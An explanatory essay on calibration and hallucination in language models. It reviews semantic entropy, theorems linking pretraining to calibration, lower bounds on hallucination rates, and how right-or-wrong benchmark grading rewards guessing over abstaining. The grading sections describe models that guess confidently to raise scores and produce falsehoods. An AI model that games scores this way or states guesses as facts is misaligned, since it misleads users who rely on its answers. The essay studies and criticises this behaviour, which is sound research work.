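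The method is meant to detect errors that change from one sample to the next. A model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might name the right protein variant in one sample and a wrong one in another. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, and say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If all 50 answers had been "Sydney", the semantic entropy would be zero and the semantic confidence 100%, just as if all 50 had been "Canberra". *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same point with two questions, one on a subject common in the training data and one on a subject rare in it. If the samples for each question agree, both questions have zero entropy, even when all the answers to the second are wrong.

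Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct hallucinated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, all ten sampled answers were identical in about 12% of cases. The problem is worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy there of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the scores overlapped so much that they separated right answers from wrong ones only 58% of the time. Classifiers that used the network's internal states did so 77% to 92% of the time.

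### Why pretraining could produce calibration

The pretraining loss depends only on the probability of the exact next token, and it includes no label marking "It's Canberra" and "Canberra" as the same claim. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to expect semantic calibration in base models.

Suppose that when a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its most frequent answer matches the reference answer only 60% of the time. We could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the answer's total probability from 70% to 60%, because 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and 0.45/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", stay the same.

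The loss rises on the 60% of questions where the top answer was right, by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the reweighted model has a lower loss. If training had already minimized the loss, no such improvement would be left. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about rescaling all texts above a probability threshold, but here the rescaling applies to a group of answers with the same meaning.

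The general result is an equivalence theorem. Let k* be the most probable meaning of the model's answers to question x, and let c(x) be its probability, which is the semantic confidence. Choose any function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level. The reweighted model multiplies the probability of each answer that means k* by exp(τ(c(x))), leaves the other answers alone, and rescales. The theorem says that these two statements are equivalent:

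1. P(the reference answer means k* | c(x) = c) = c, for every confidence level c that occurs.
2. average loss of the model ≤ average loss of the reweighted model, for every τ.

A model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence alone would lower the model's loss. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions with reference answers, and any rule for grouping answers, even one unrelated to meaning.

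The proof applies the adjustment gradually, replacing τ with ετ and increasing ε from zero. At ε = 0,

slope of the average loss = average of τ(c(x)) × (c(x) − r)

where r is 1 if the reference answer means k* and 0 otherwise. If the slope were negative for some τ, a small adjustment would lower the loss. If it were positive, the opposite adjustment, −τ, would. So statement 2 requires a slope of zero for every τ, which is possible only if c(x) and r have the same average at each confidence level, and that is statement 1. In the other direction, calibration makes every slope zero, and because the loss curve bends upwards, a point with zero slope is a minimum.

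### What the network has to predict about itself

The theorem concerns whole answers, but the network outputs one token at a time. To make "Canberra" less likely as a final answer, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change exactly. When the network chooses its next token,

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (exp(τ) − 1) × g]

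where g is the probability that the finished answer will mean k* if this token comes next. In the example, exp(τ) is 0.643. The token "Canberra" has g = 1, so its factor is 0.643. "Sydney" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. A neutral opening such as "The" leaves the answer open, so if g is still 0.7 after it, its factor is 1 − 0.357 × 0.7 = 0.75.

The network therefore needs two quantities, the semantic confidence at the start and g for each possible next token. To compute them, it has to predict which answer it is likely to give, but not which answer is right. A second theorem shows that if the network can compute both, a small extra circuit can do the reweighting. But a network won't necessarily learn every improvement it could represent, so part of the argument remains a conjecture.

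| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Semantic calibration is equivalent to having no useful reweighting of the top meaning | Proved |
| If the network can compute its semantic confidence and g, it can represent the reweighting simply | Proved |
| Training can then learn the reweighting easily | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |

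The last step is the hardest to assess. Nakkiran and colleagues consider it a weak assumption, because it requires only that no easy improvement remains, not that the model is the best possible one. But the guaranteed improvements are small. A version of the theorem for imperfect calibration implies that if confidence and accuracy differ by d on average, some reweighting would lower the loss by at least 2d². That is only 0.02 per answer for a gap of 10 percentage points, and 0.005 for a gap of 5. Experiments are needed to show whether pretraining reliably finds gains of this size.

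The theory also helps explain why base language models avoid the overconfidence of some image classifiers. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, whereas developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the number of errors falls.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. A researcher can test this condition without knowing any of the right answers.

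### Base models, tuned models and chains of thought

They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations, using models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that OpenAI chose because they were hard for its models). Five solved examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, using up to 10,000 questions per set, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

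| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Chain of thought, on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, size made little difference to calibration. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model that gets most trivia questions wrong can still be calibrated if its answers are scattered and its semantic confidence is correspondingly low.

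Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the team also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a form of preference tuning that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The DPO model was much worse calibrated than the other two, as the theory predicts, because DPO's loss doesn't reward honest probabilities. But the comparison covers only one family of small models and doesn't test reinforcement learning. The team attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in the November 2025 abstract, and to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general in the abstract of the version for the 2026 ICLR conference.

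Reinforcement learning is also likely to cause overconfidence. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual reward for verifiable tasks depends only on whether the answer is right, so a confident error is penalised no more than a hesitant one. A model then does best by always giving its favoured answer, like the system built for accuracy in the previous section. Its semantic confidence becomes 100%, even if that answer is right only 70% of the time.

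Chains of thought caused the opposite error in base models, making them underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains on a school mathematics problem end in 42 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers, so the semantic confidence in 42 is 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to such problems was almost always right, even when its share was fairly small, so 60% was much too low. The same base models were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself wasn't the cause.

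This is consistent with the theory. Before a model works through a hard problem, it usually can't predict which answer it will reach, so it can't make the early adjustments that calibration would require. If it could predict the answer, the chain of thought would be largely unnecessary.

To test this explanation directly, the team gave five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the network. They trained the adapter on the model's own sampled answers to GSM8K problems, right or wrong. Its task was to predict the distribution of those answers immediately, without any reasoning steps. They then measured how far the prediction fell short on new problems:

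gap = average of −ln(probability the adapter gives to a sampled answer) − semantic entropy

The gap is zero if the adapter reproduces the model's own distribution exactly. The 15 cases covered three answer styles for each of the five models. Where the gap was small, the model was well calibrated. The chain-of-thought cases had large gaps and large calibration errors, and so did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. These results support the self-prediction condition well, although 15 cases from one model family and one question set can't rule out that hard tasks independently cause both the large gaps and the poor calibration.

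### Results from 2026

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reach a more favourable conclusion about post-trained models. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, sampling ten per prompt. In both instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, they found that agreement among the final answers was well calibrated, but the token-based scores and the percentages the models stated were not.

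This result seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning and chains of thought spoil semantic calibration, possibly because the two were measured differently. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately and counted how many of the ten answers marked it as correct. Most options are wrong, so much of the test consists of rejecting them.

For arithmetic problems, Müller and colleagues grouped answers by the final number, which is much closer to the Apple team's method, and both teams used GSM8K. But one of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even for a badly calibrated model. For example, if accuracy is 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% at confidences of 15%, 35%, 55%, 75% and 95%, the correlation is 1, although the model is underconfident by up to 45 points. Müller and colleagues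 also report ECE, and their results show that agreement remains informative in long answers, but not that the underconfidence on GSM8K has gone away. The results also don't refute the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration in these cases but doesn't rule it out.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report a much worse effect of post-training. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, and counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. Each base model made 38 to 104 such errors, and each tuned model made 560 to 2,061. The chat format was only part of the cause. When three tuned models got the same plain prompts as the base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors.

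That measure uses token probabilities, but Huang and colleagues also resampled the tuned models' confident errors ten times each. The model kept giving the same wrong name in 68.4% of cases. They report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones 78% of the time in base models and only 51% in tuned ones, which is no better than chance.

Instruction tuning alone can't explain a figure as low as 51%, because all six models that Farquhar and colleagues used to get 79% were also instruction-tuned. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes identical answers more likely, and they describe doing so for errors that the models had already made with near certainty. If the 51% comes largely from such errors, it shows how badly the score does where it was already known to fail, and is weaker evidence about ordinary questions. The newer models may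 also have become more repetitive. Running both procedures on the same models would settle how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this yet.

Several teams are trying to restore the lost information. Lamb and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that choosing a suitable sampling temperature was a simple and effective way to improve semantic calibration. An overconfident model needs a higher temperature, which spreads its answers out. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* instead trains models to vary their answers more, so that errors are less likely to repeat. Yu and colleagues change the reinforcement learning reward to account for the meaning of the answers.

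### Where the result applies

The theory strictly covers only questions from the same distribution as the training text. No base model trains only on trivia, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training text is varied enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each of their four question sets. They don't expect this to hold for TruthfulQA. In the earlier example, 60% of texts say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that matches those texts has a semantic confidence of 60% in the misconception, but it would be wrong every time on a set of such questions.

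Even on suitable questions, the result covers only the most frequent meaning. In the Australian example, calibration supports reading the 70% for Canberra as a chance of being right, but doesn't support reading the 22% for Sydney the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect calibration for all the meanings at once, because the network would have to learn a far larger set of adjustments.

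The confidence is also calculated from a set of samples, but a user normally reads only one answer. As the 70/30 example in the previous section showed, a single sampled answer is right less often than the most frequent one. At a semantic confidence of 70%, at most 58% of a calibrated model's single answers are right. This can fall to 49% (0.7²) if the right answer never appears among the samples when the most frequent one is wrong. To reach 70%, a program would have to draw the set of samples, group them by meaning and return the most frequent meaning, which takes about 50 times as much computation as generating a single answer.

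A user who gets "Sydney" can't see that the model would have said "Canberra" in most other samples. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found a similar problem in nine deployed, instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the right concept had a probability of at least 20% at the token where the answer was decided.

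## Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A model can give a wrong answer even when its probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a woman whose date of birth never appeared in the training text. If we ignore leap years and seasonal variation in births, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%. These probabilities are calibrated, because any given date is right for about one such woman in 365. But the decoder outputs a single date, which is wrong 99.7% of the time, and the user reads "Her birthday is 3 July" without seeing the probability behind it.

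Greedy decoding does no better than sampling here because all the dates are equally likely. The model could avoid the error only by writing something like "I don't know", and a base model writes that only about as often as people do in similar texts. Some prompts, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", have no true completion. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a model is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text contains no such retractions.

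Chat models make the same kind of error. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three answers are too few to estimate the model's probabilities, though we would expect this kind of scatter from a nearly flat distribution.

Calibration error can be zero even when a model hallucinates every answer, as long as it states 0% confidence each time. If the model were always right and still stated 0%, its calibration error would be 100%.

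### Estimating how many facts are missing

How often a calibrated model has to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Nobody can count these facts directly, so they have to be estimated. Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations that occur exactly once.

A corpus might contain 500 statements about birthdays, with 100 people mentioned once each and another 100 mentioned four times each. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance (100 out of 500) that the person in it appears nowhere else in the corpus. The next new statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

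Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. In their setting, a model generates text without a prompt, every training document is true, and each contains at most one fact. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also appear, on average, with that frequency in natural text. In our corpus, statements already in the training data make up about 80% of future text. A model that only repeated those statements would produce them 100% of the time, 20 points too often. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that aren't in its training data. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones, and nearly all the plausible ones are false.

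Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a large corpus. The term with 300 is tiny only if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do for statements like Kalai and Vempala's example about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Changing the name, the dish, the place or the day produces another plausible statement, which is almost certainly false. A birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so this term comes to 300/364, or 82 points. That is far more than 20%, and the bound then guarantees nothing. To cover birthdays, we need a later theorem.

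### Why generating is harder than judging

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues obtained a more general bound by comparing the task of generating a valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. Their test for Is-It-Valid is an equal mix of true texts drawn from the training distribution and false texts drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods.

Any language model can serve as the judge. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| standing for the number of texts in each. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the test, then

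err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their real share of the training distribution. The proof takes the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. The judge may accept a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting it adds that much to err_iiv. But the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err.
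2. The judge may reject a true text. Suppose the rejected true texts make up a share b of the training distribution, and therefore b/2 of the test. The model gives everything below the threshold, true or false, a total probability within δ of b. True texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to falsehoods.

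Adding the two parts gives the bound, which doesn't depend on the network's design or on predicting one token at a time. The calibration term δ is the size of the loss slope in the earlier argument about rescaling probabilities. Since that slope is zero at a minimum, a well-trained and sufficiently flexible model should have a small δ.

With a prompt, the same reasoning applies to the possible responses. Take the woman with the unknown birthday, and assume that the training distribution always answers such questions with a date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date 1/365, which is just below it, and the judge rejects them all. It is then wrong about every true text in the test and right about every false one, so err_iiv is 50%. The model and the training distribution both put all their probability below the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is

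err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.73%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

For a whole collection of such questions, Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples, N. Answers of "I don't know" don't count towards the singletons. If each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, then with a probability of at least 99%

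err ≥ sr − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to a question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, instead of 82 points. They also show that a calibrated learning algorithm can get close to this minimum. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, abstaining as often as the training distribution does. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20%, with δ = 0.

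| Training examples | Calibrated model must be wrong at least | The memorizing algorithm is wrong at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues leave out these small corrections when they write that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once. The memorizing algorithm gets every one of these singletons right, though the result is easy to misread as a claim that models get them wrong. The algorithm's errors concern people who never appeared in the data, and the singletons only let us estimate how many such errors to expect.

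### How realistic the assumptions are

In the theorem, the model produces falsehoods even though its training text contains none. Real training text contains many errors, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Kalai and colleagues expect these errors to raise the rate of falsehoods further, though they don't prove a bound for that case.

The assumption also affects what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. "Wikipedia" here means the whole distribution of documents the training sample came from, so a true statement that never appears in that distribution would count as a hallucination. This hardly matters for birthdays, where each person has only one right date, but it could matter in a field with many true statements that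 nobody has written down.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary restricts the result much more. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for hallucinations about such facts, or about facts that appear many times. They put the titles of books and articles in the second group, since publications usually appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and courts have fined lawyers for submitting them. Most of these must have a different cause, perhaps limited capacity, because a network has to store much more than titles.

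The more general bound covers some of these other causes. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't match "her mind" or "his mind" to the right sentence. If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on. More data also wouldn't help a model decrypt a message without the key, even though a definite rule links the encrypted text to the answer. If the model can't break the cipher, the bound requires it to be wrong nearly every time, abstain or be miscalibrated.

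In Kalai and Vempala's setting, which has no prompts, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives statements match how often they appear in text. This differs from the everyday sense of calibration, in which confidence matches accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model may give a sentence about Einstein's birthday a probability of one in a million because one sentence in a million states it, even though the sentence is certainly true.

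The δ in the later theorem is also a weak test, because it compares only two totals, one for the model and one for the training distribution, at one threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability passes with δ = 0, although it has learned nothing. This weakness is an advantage for a lower bound, because the bound then applies to any model that passes even this minimal test. But it also means a model can fail the test and still be calibrated in the everyday sense.

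### Avoiding errors by abstaining

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the idea that nobody can prevent hallucinations, though the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, might suggest it. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample, a program with a database of answers and a calculator. It answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and otherwise outputs "I don't know". In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations aren't inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

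We can calculate what abstaining costs in the birthday case. Suppose 80% of questions concern people in the training data and 20% concern people who aren't, and the training distribution always answers with a date. A model answers the known 80% correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest, so it never makes an error. All its responses have a probability of 1, which is above the threshold. In the training distribution, only the known dates, 80% of the total, are above it. The difference, δ, is 20 points. The judge rejects the true dates of the unknown people, which make up 10% of the test, so the bound becomes

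err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − 0.2

which is slightly below zero and so allows a model with no errors.

Every date this model gives is right and has 100% confidence, so its answers are perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense. It still fails Kalai and colleagues' test of calibration, which compares a model with the text it imitates, because it outputs "I don't know" where people would have written a date.

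Avoiding all errors may also make a model less useful. The program with the database and calculator makes no errors, for example, but it can't write a letter. According to theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite, a model that does more than repeat its training text must, for many kinds of language, either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones.

### Testing the trade-off

If the theory is right, a developer could reduce hallucinations by making a model less calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on models small enough to control completely. (The final version came out in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers.)

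Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on real film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model picks the film based on the co-star alone, so it can name a film that the first actor wasn't in. Miao and Kearns then varied how often facts repeated in the training data. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

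At the top of that range, the bound holds only if miscalibration is at least about 50 points. Miscalibration rose with the share of facts seen once, but Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly. Their results therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. In one experiment, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times each. In T5-Small, miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The repetition shifted probability towards facts the model had learned well and away from uncertain ones, where it mostly guesses. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular attribute stayed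 about the same after the repetition began, whereas without the repetition it kept slowly improving.

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | little or no effect | fewer hallucinations |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | fewer hallucinations | more hallucinations |

The GPT-2 models are autoregressive in the same way as current chat models, whereas T5 has a separate component that reads the whole input first. For GPT-2, repeating examples early reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10%, and repeating them late made things worse, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what chat model developers could expect. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

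Their results give developers a reason to reconsider the common practice of removing duplicates from training data. Deduplication can turn a fact that appeared several times into one that appears once, and the theory links such facts to hallucination. But developers remove duplicates to help models generalize, and the experiments tested only recall of particular facts, so they don't show how much duplication is best overall.

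### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but it can also make the model overconfident. Both increase miscalibration, and only abstaining prevents errors.

The best-known example is GPT-4, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse with reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots of this change and comment that post-training reduced hallucination but worsened calibration, as their theory suggests. However, they note that the plots measure calibration on a multiple-choice test, whereas their theorem concerns the calibration of generated facts. A model can't lower its error rate by saying "I don't know" when the only options are A, B, C and D, so the worse calibration on this test did not itself result from abstaining.

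Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using two versions of the prompt and about 600,000 prompts in total. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones weren't noticeably better calibrated.

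The probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. For each model, Plaut and colleagues calculated how often a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answer had the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
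| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Across all 14 models, this measure of discrimination rose strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83). Calibration error had a correlation of −0.21 with accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models will be better at separating right from wrong answers but no better calibrated. The conclusion about calibration is less certain. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with accuracy runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration might improve considerably with accuracy. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

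Like the earlier forecaster whose 75% always meant rain, these chat models give numbers that anyone with a record of past results can learn to use. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability below which a program should discard the model's answer and abstain. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. With either penalty, the models scored substantially better when the program could abstain.

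The probabilities therefore still contain a good deal of usable information after post-training, even though preference tuning makes agreement among a model's sampled answers a less well calibrated measure of its confidence. How the model handles an uncertain answer depends partly on what developers reward.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy on such a test. An answer's expected score equals its chance of being right, and "I don't know" always scores 0. If a question has a finite number of possible answers and one of them is right, at least one answer must have a chance above zero, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

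The gain from guessing can be very small. A guess at an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so 1,000 guesses earn about 2.7 points and produce about 997 falsehoods. A model that said "I don't know" 1,000 times would score 0. Giving models a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this grading is in ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where another language model scores each response from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair response with some hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, which might well include "I don't know".

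*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of this work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini was slightly more accurate, so it would rank first on accuracy alone.

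The proof shows what a test-taker should do to get the highest score. It doesn't establish whether benchmark scores are a major reason deployed models hallucinate, which is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much hallucination results. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward can encourage hallucination more directly, because training then uses the score to update the model.

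### Putting a price on errors

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If an answer has a probability q of being right and an error costs L points, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × L

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when q is above a chosen confidence t.

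| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at q = 60% | At q = 80% | At q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The first version of the 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. That would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The 2026 article gives the correct figure, 3.)

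Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this scoring, not just specialized tests of hallucination. If the penalty isn't stated, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and either a cautious model or a reckless one may score higher. Stating it lets the same model guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

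The 2026 article tests this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered normally and then with a simple safeguard, in which it wrote two independent answers, gave the first if it judged that they agreed, and otherwise abstained. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the model was not supposed to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

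Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The experiment shows that stated penalties would reward a developer for adding such a safeguard, but it doesn't test whether training with those penalties would make the models themselves more cautious.

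Some current evaluations already address part of the problem. The article mentions a recent metric called the net score, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets a fixed confidence threshold of 50% for answering, which is too low for questions such as the capacity limit of a lift. The article suggests stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can take it into account. Other evaluations report hallucination separately from accuracy. According to the blog Live in the Future, hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience benchmark are 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The blog also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so the 86% can't be a share of all questions. If it is the share of errors among the questions the model didn't get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only about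 6%.

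## Whether uncertainty is encoded inside the model and used

When four leading models answered SimpleQA with heavy penalties for errors, they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Perhaps nothing inside them distinguished the questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't, or perhaps something did but had too little effect on what they wrote. In the first case, a developer would have to teach the model something new, and in the second, make better use of what it already computes.

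Researchers often write that a model "represents" its uncertainty. They can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. An observer can compute the uncertainty from the model's outputs.
2. An observer can read it from the model's internal state, before the model writes anything.
3. That internal state affects the model's behaviour, so changing the state changes what the model writes.
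4. The state does this accurately even on new kinds of question.

A model's uncertainty can be estimated from its outputs or measured in its internal activations. The model uses that uncertainty only if the internal signal affects what it outputs, and the signal is reliable only if it also works on kinds of questions where nobody has tested it. Semantic confidence can be estimated from outputs, since anyone can compute it by sampling answers and counting them.

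### Degrees of belief

None of these levels requires a model to believe anything, but many papers also attribute to models degrees of belief in claims, which philosophers call credences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) asks whether researchers mean these attributions literally, whether they are true, and whether current methods could measure a model's credences.

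They argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model has some degree of confidence. If a researcher says a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, that confidence is about the film, not about which token comes next. Some researchers also write that they want models to be honest. Calibrated numbers alone wouldn't show this, because a model could produce them by imitating a calibrated person, without being honest about its own state.

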